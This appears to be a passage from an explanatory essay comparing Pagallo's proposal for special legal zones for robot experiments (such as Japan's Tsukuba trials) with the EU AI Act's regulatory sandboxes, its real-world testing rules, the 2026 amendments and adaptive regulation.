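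Proportionality is more awkward for Pagallo. It requires an experiment's expected benefits to justify its risks, but the experiment is meant to discover those risks. Philipsen and colleagues raise a similar objection to Ranchordás, who had earlier proposed a proportionality test for deciding whether any experiment could go ahead. They argue that too many of the risks and benefits are unknown beforehand, so relying on this test alone could leave officials unable to act. This is Pagallo's vicious circle at an earlier stage, because the missing data block the experiment that would supply them.

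A government can escape the circle by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, which it can do without knowing how likely that outcome is. It might begin with light, slow robots on a few streets, and allow heavier or faster ones only after those have a good record. Philipsen and colleagues propose time limits, insurance, openness and a plan for stopping early. They also advise against a loose, trial-and-error approach where the harm to individuals would be serious or irreversible.

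These measures reduce the risk, but the people nearby still bear what remains. Brandeis's assurance that the rest of the country would be safe does not cover residents of the state that runs the experiment. Heldeweg warns against turning citizens into guinea pigs, and notes that the law may also impose duties on third parties for the sake of an experiment, such as a ban on demonstrations near an experimental nuclear fusion plant. The developer may profit and people everywhere benefit from the knowledge, but the residents face most of the danger.

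Consent would help, but it is difficult to obtain on a public street. Philipsen and colleagues think people should always know when they are part of an experiment and should be able to withdraw, but a resident can withdraw from a robot trial only by avoiding the pavement. The city council can agree on residents' behalf, as Tsukuba's did when it applied for its exemption, but a majority's agreement is weaker than the consent a patient gives before a medical trial.

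Compensation is easier to arrange. The state would probably have to guarantee payment, because insurers may be unable to price cover for an unfamiliar machine and high premiums could shut out small firms. That would be reasonable, since taxpayers in general gain from the results. However, money cannot make up for a death, and Pagallo himself calls it intolerable to release machines and wait for casualties to reveal the risk. Testing machines in an unsupervised zone would mean doing the same on a smaller scale.

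Supervision, though, makes the results less informative. Philipsen and colleagues give the example of marking self-driving cars so that other drivers can recognise them. Those drivers then know they are part of an experiment, but they probably also drive differently, so the trial no longer shows what would happen with unmarked cars. Safety staff and chosen routes, like those in Tsukuba, have the same effect.

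## How do AI sandboxes and adaptive regulation compare with the proposal?

### Where sandboxes came from

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for firms with new financial technology (fintech). Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. Pagallo was also writing about special zones in 2016, but Ahern does not credit him with any part in the FCA's scheme.

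An older case comes closer to what Pagallo had in mind. In 2004, when no regulations for mobile money existed yet, the Philippine central bank let two telephone companies try it out under relaxed rules and close supervision. Five years later the bank issued general guidelines on electronic money. The EU had started with legislation instead, and later had to replace its first directive on electronic money. Pagallo recommends the Philippine order, though the two cases differ in too many ways to prove which order works better.

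By 2024, 19 of the 27 EU member states had fintech sandboxes. Some sandboxes relax the law for participants, while others only offer a regulator's advice. France's data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because participants get no exemption from the law.

### The AI Act's two instruments

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans a few uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, a provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. In most cases the provider carries out this assessment itself. The Act also lets providers test a system before selling it, either in a regulatory sandbox (Articles 57 to 59) or in real-world conditions (Articles 60 and 61).

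A company with recruitment software could choose to apply to a sandbox. If the national authority accepts it, the two agree on a sandbox plan, which sets the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods of the tests. Officials then advise the company on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the software marks down women and the company cannot correct this, the officials can stop the tests. A company that finishes can get written proof of what it did and an exit report on the results. The bodies that later check the software must count these documents in its favour, but the documents do not certify that the software complies.

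The main legal concession is that authorities may not fine a company under the AI Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the officials responsible for them took part and gave advice.

The protection from fines in a sandbox may matter little, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, and a sandbox comes before that stage. On this reading, a company in a sandbox has few duties to breach. Ahern thinks the relevant duties do apply there, since otherwise the Act would not need to rule out fines. Even then, a company that breaches a duty has still broken the law, though it isn't fined.

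Article 59 goes further by letting participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if they are developing AI for a substantial public interest such as health or transport. They must follow several safeguards and show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. Ahern expects few companies to find the exception worth the trouble.

Under Article 60, the recruitment company could instead try its software on real applicants without joining a sandbox. It would need a testing plan and the informed consent of the people taking part. The test could last six months and be extended once for another six. Because the test doesn't count as putting the software on the market, the company wouldn't have to complete the usual assessment first, but the Act's outright bans would still apply.

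The table compares both instruments with the Tsukuba trials.

| | Special zone (Tsukuba) | AI Act sandbox | Real-world testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A city asks the national government for an exemption | A company asks a national authority for a place | A company submits a plan to the authority that polices the market |
| What the law relaxes | Vehicle standards and road-use rules on chosen routes | Fines, and some limits on reusing personal data | Most duties that come with putting a system on the market |
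| Duration | More than three years | Whatever the plan sets | Six months, renewable once |
| Who pays for harm | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | The provider, under ordinary liability law | The provider, under ordinary liability law |
| How lessons reach lawmakers | Officials evaluate the exemption and consider extending it nationwide | Exit reports, and annual reports that may recommend changing the Act | No report on lessons learned |

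The EU sandbox is therefore mainly supervised guidance. Real-world testing gives companies more legal leeway, but Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, reports the criticism that regulators learn little from it and companies use it as a last step before launch. In Tsukuba, a single trial both relaxed the law and produced the evidence for changing it. The AI Act comes closest to this when a company tests in real-world conditions inside a sandbox, because the company gets the leeway and the authority still has to report. The authority can also waive the six-month limit on such tests, which matters because the Tsukuba trial lasted more than a year.

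The two schemes also differ in purpose. Tsukuba's officials wanted to know whether Japan should keep a rule that blocked the robots, whereas officials in an AI sandbox mostly help companies comply with rules the EU has already chosen. Pagallo wanted lawmakers to experiment before settling the primary rules, but the AI Act settles them first.

Sandboxes only partly resolve the deadlock Pagallo described. He said strict liability would keep companies from testing robots, and Ahern warns that liability for harm during the tests may likewise keep companies out of the sandboxes. She suggests compulsory insurance, which would protect victims, but insurers would have difficulty pricing an unfamiliar risk. Pagallo's digital *peculium* would have capped the owner's losses. The AI Act contains nothing like it, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI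 liability.

### The position in late 2026

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In June 2025 Ahern found only one, in Spain. Five other countries were preparing one, four had announced their intentions, and 16 had published no detailed plans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It lets the Commission's AI Office open its own sandbox, and it merges the plan for real-world tests into the sandbox plan. The Commission's detailed rules for the sandboxes must now also cover how authorities cooperate and who supervises the use of personal data. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), published that September, describes much of the Act's system for experiments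 as designed but not yet operational.

The most important change for Pagallo's subject concerns physical machines. Article 60 originally covered uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The amendment extends it to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. A new Article 60a allows member states to permit tests of AI in vehicles on roads, and in aircraft and trains. A state that does so must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. Its authorities must then remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to public infrastructure.

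Article 60a is the closest thing to a *Tokku* in the AI Act. It gives member states the power to make rules, so it is a secondary rule in Hart's sense, and the conditions in each state's framework will be primary rules. But it has no equivalent of the Japanese evaluation committee. The tests are meant to show whether a machine meets the Act's requirements, and states do not have to assess whether those requirements are right.

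EU policy is moving towards more leeway for sandboxes in every field. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for them. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the non-binding proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on a set of principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Council of the EU noted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. A recommendation cannot itself create an exemption from the AI Act, so its effect will depend on what other laws allow.

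### What sandboxes have achieved

The best measurements of sandboxes' effects come from finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the FCA's sandbox, which admitted firms in successive groups, so they could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that had not yet joined. Entering the sandbox raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15% and its probability of raising capital by about 50%. Comparing firms this way reduces the worry that the FCA picked firms investors would have backed anyway.

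These figures show that a sandbox can help the firms inside it, but not that the FCA learned to write better rules, which is what Pagallo's proposal depends on. Ruschemeier notes a similar bias among researchers, who have judged sandboxes mainly by whether they promote innovation and market access. A 2020 World Bank review that Ahern cites found mixed results even on competition. It also found that sandboxes take up a great deal of regulators' time and help only a few firms, while simple advice services can reach many more.

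Spain's AI sandbox is too new to have comparable results. Officials chose 12 projects from 44 applications, including a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, an early-warning system for incidents in crowds and a telephone service that monitors patients. They picked a varied group to learn about many sectors, and planned to publish technical guides based on the work. That variety should uncover many different legal problems, but it also makes the projects harder to compare.

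Ahern's first concern about the AI sandboxes is whether authorities have the capacity to run them. An authority that supervises the crowd-monitoring system needs engineers who understand the model and lawyers who can judge its effect on privacy and freedom of assembly. A small country may struggle to hire both. Member states can share a sandbox, but in mid-2025 Ahern saw no sign that any planned to.

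Her second concern is coordination. If 27 authorities interpret the same Act differently, companies may choose the most lenient sandbox. Pagallo's experimental federalism makes this concern harder to assess, because he welcomed competition between legal systems as a way of learning. But in his example, American states could pass different laws on self-driving cars and compare the accidents. EU authorities all have to apply the same AI Act, so one that is more lenient about what counts as adequate human oversight may just be making a mistake. They can still experiment with procedure, for example by comparing short trials with long ones, or a single contact point with several regulators.

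The third concern is whether companies will want to join. They would have to show regulators their trade secrets and possibly their failures, and would not get a certificate. A company that follows official technical standards gets a legal presumption that its system complies, and Ahern expects large companies to prefer that route. That route was still mostly unavailable in October 2026, when only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The delay gives sandboxes a temporary advantage in countries that have them.

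If mainly small firms apply to the sandboxes, regulators will learn most about small firms' products. Ruschemeier would accept that, since she wants to exclude the major technology companies and limit access for other wealthy firms. This would stop them from using public money to speed up their launches, but regulators would then have to learn about the most widely used systems in some other way.

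### Rules that lawmakers expect to revise

Pagallo's experiments are provisional but meant to lead to lasting rules. Adaptive regulation keeps those rules open to revision as well. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, among others, argues that lawmakers should plan for revision when they first write the rules. This approach suits machines whose software keeps changing after the trial.

A rule of this kind needs a trigger, which is a date or event that requires officials to reconsider it. Suppose a city allows delivery robots on its pavements and expects three injuries a year. The law might require the council to review the robots' speed limit after any year with more than five injuries. If injuries occur independently and the true average is three, chance alone would set off a review about one year in twelve. If the true average doubled to six, the council would still miss the change in about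 45% of years. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but cause more needless reviews. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which mistake is worse, and a needless review usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous rule in place.

Pagallo explains why lawmakers should experiment, but says less about what should make them act on the results. Triggers such as Japan's compulsory evaluation of its zones would fill this gap.

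The AI Act has several triggers of its own. Article 112 requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review, and the 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The EU justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps. The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, largely because of the EU's own delays in getting technical standards and national authorities ready. The amendment does not cite results from any sandbox in explaining these changes.

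Both changes had to go through the EU's full legislative process. For some narrower matters, the amendment lets the Commission act alone. For example, the Commission can limit duplicate requirements in the AI Act where other product-safety law already gives equal protection. This power is a clearer example of a rule of change than most of what happens inside a sandbox.

*Testbed Europe* argues, however, that the Act's openness to continual experiment makes it a less stable legal environment than people would like to believe. A company that had already paid to meet the August 2026 deadline for high-risk recruitment software gained little from the postponement, while a competitor that had done nothing gained 16 more months to comply. If companies come to expect such delays, they have less reason to prepare on time.

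Officials also need a record of what they have learned, since staff leave and a trial in one country may help officials in another. The AI Act requires sandbox authorities to publish annual reports, or at least summaries, covering incidents and lessons, with recommendations for revising the Act where relevant. Exit reports on individual projects are more detailed, but authorities can publish them only if the company agrees. Companies with embarrassing results have the most reason to refuse, so the public record may make the tests look more successful than they were.

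A system that learns in this way is a form of what political scientists call "experimentalist governance". Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this model from their study of the EU. Central and local bodies agree on general goals, which local bodies then pursue in their own ways. The local bodies report on their performance and compare it with that of others, and everyone then revises the goals and methods based on the results. Ben Crum (2025) applies the idea to the AI Act.

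The sandboxes broadly fit the model. The Act sets the goals, national authorities run the sandboxes, and a board of member states' representatives helps them exchange what they learn. The model's main addition to Pagallo's experimental federalism is the duty to report and compare. A state that experiments by itself may keep poor records or hide a failure, and its neighbours may never examine the results. The model also depends on local bodies having real freedom to try different methods. That freedom is in tension with Ahern's call for consistency, and the Commission will have to settle in its detailed rules how much the sandboxes may differ.

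### Pagallo's later work

Pagallo returned to drones in *The Governance of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), written with Eleonora Bassi. By then the EU had taken over responsibility for small drones from national authorities such as Italy's ENAC. Pagallo and Bassi distinguish three models of governance in EU drone law. The first, found in aviation law, combines top-down regulation with non-binding guidance. The second, found in data protection law, sets principles and holds operators accountable for meeting them. The third consists of legal experiments and ways of coordinating them.

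The experiments are recognisably those of Pagallo's earlier papers, but they are now one part of a larger system. Pagallo and Bassi do not use Hart's terms when they summarise the three models. The change fits the 2019 paper on the middle-out approach, which already described governance as a mixture of primary and secondary rules.

In 2025 Pagallo wrote about the AI Act and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models are a difficult case for his original proposal because a chatbot on the internet can't be confined the way a city can confine a delivery robot to a few streets. They also show how quickly lawmakers can need new primary rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations.

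The Act now relies partly on a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose models. The Commission and the board of member states must monitor whether the code is working, and officials can revise it without amending the Act. The AI Office's planned sandbox could add evidence from tests, since it would cover many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It would be a special zone defined by type of product rather than by location.
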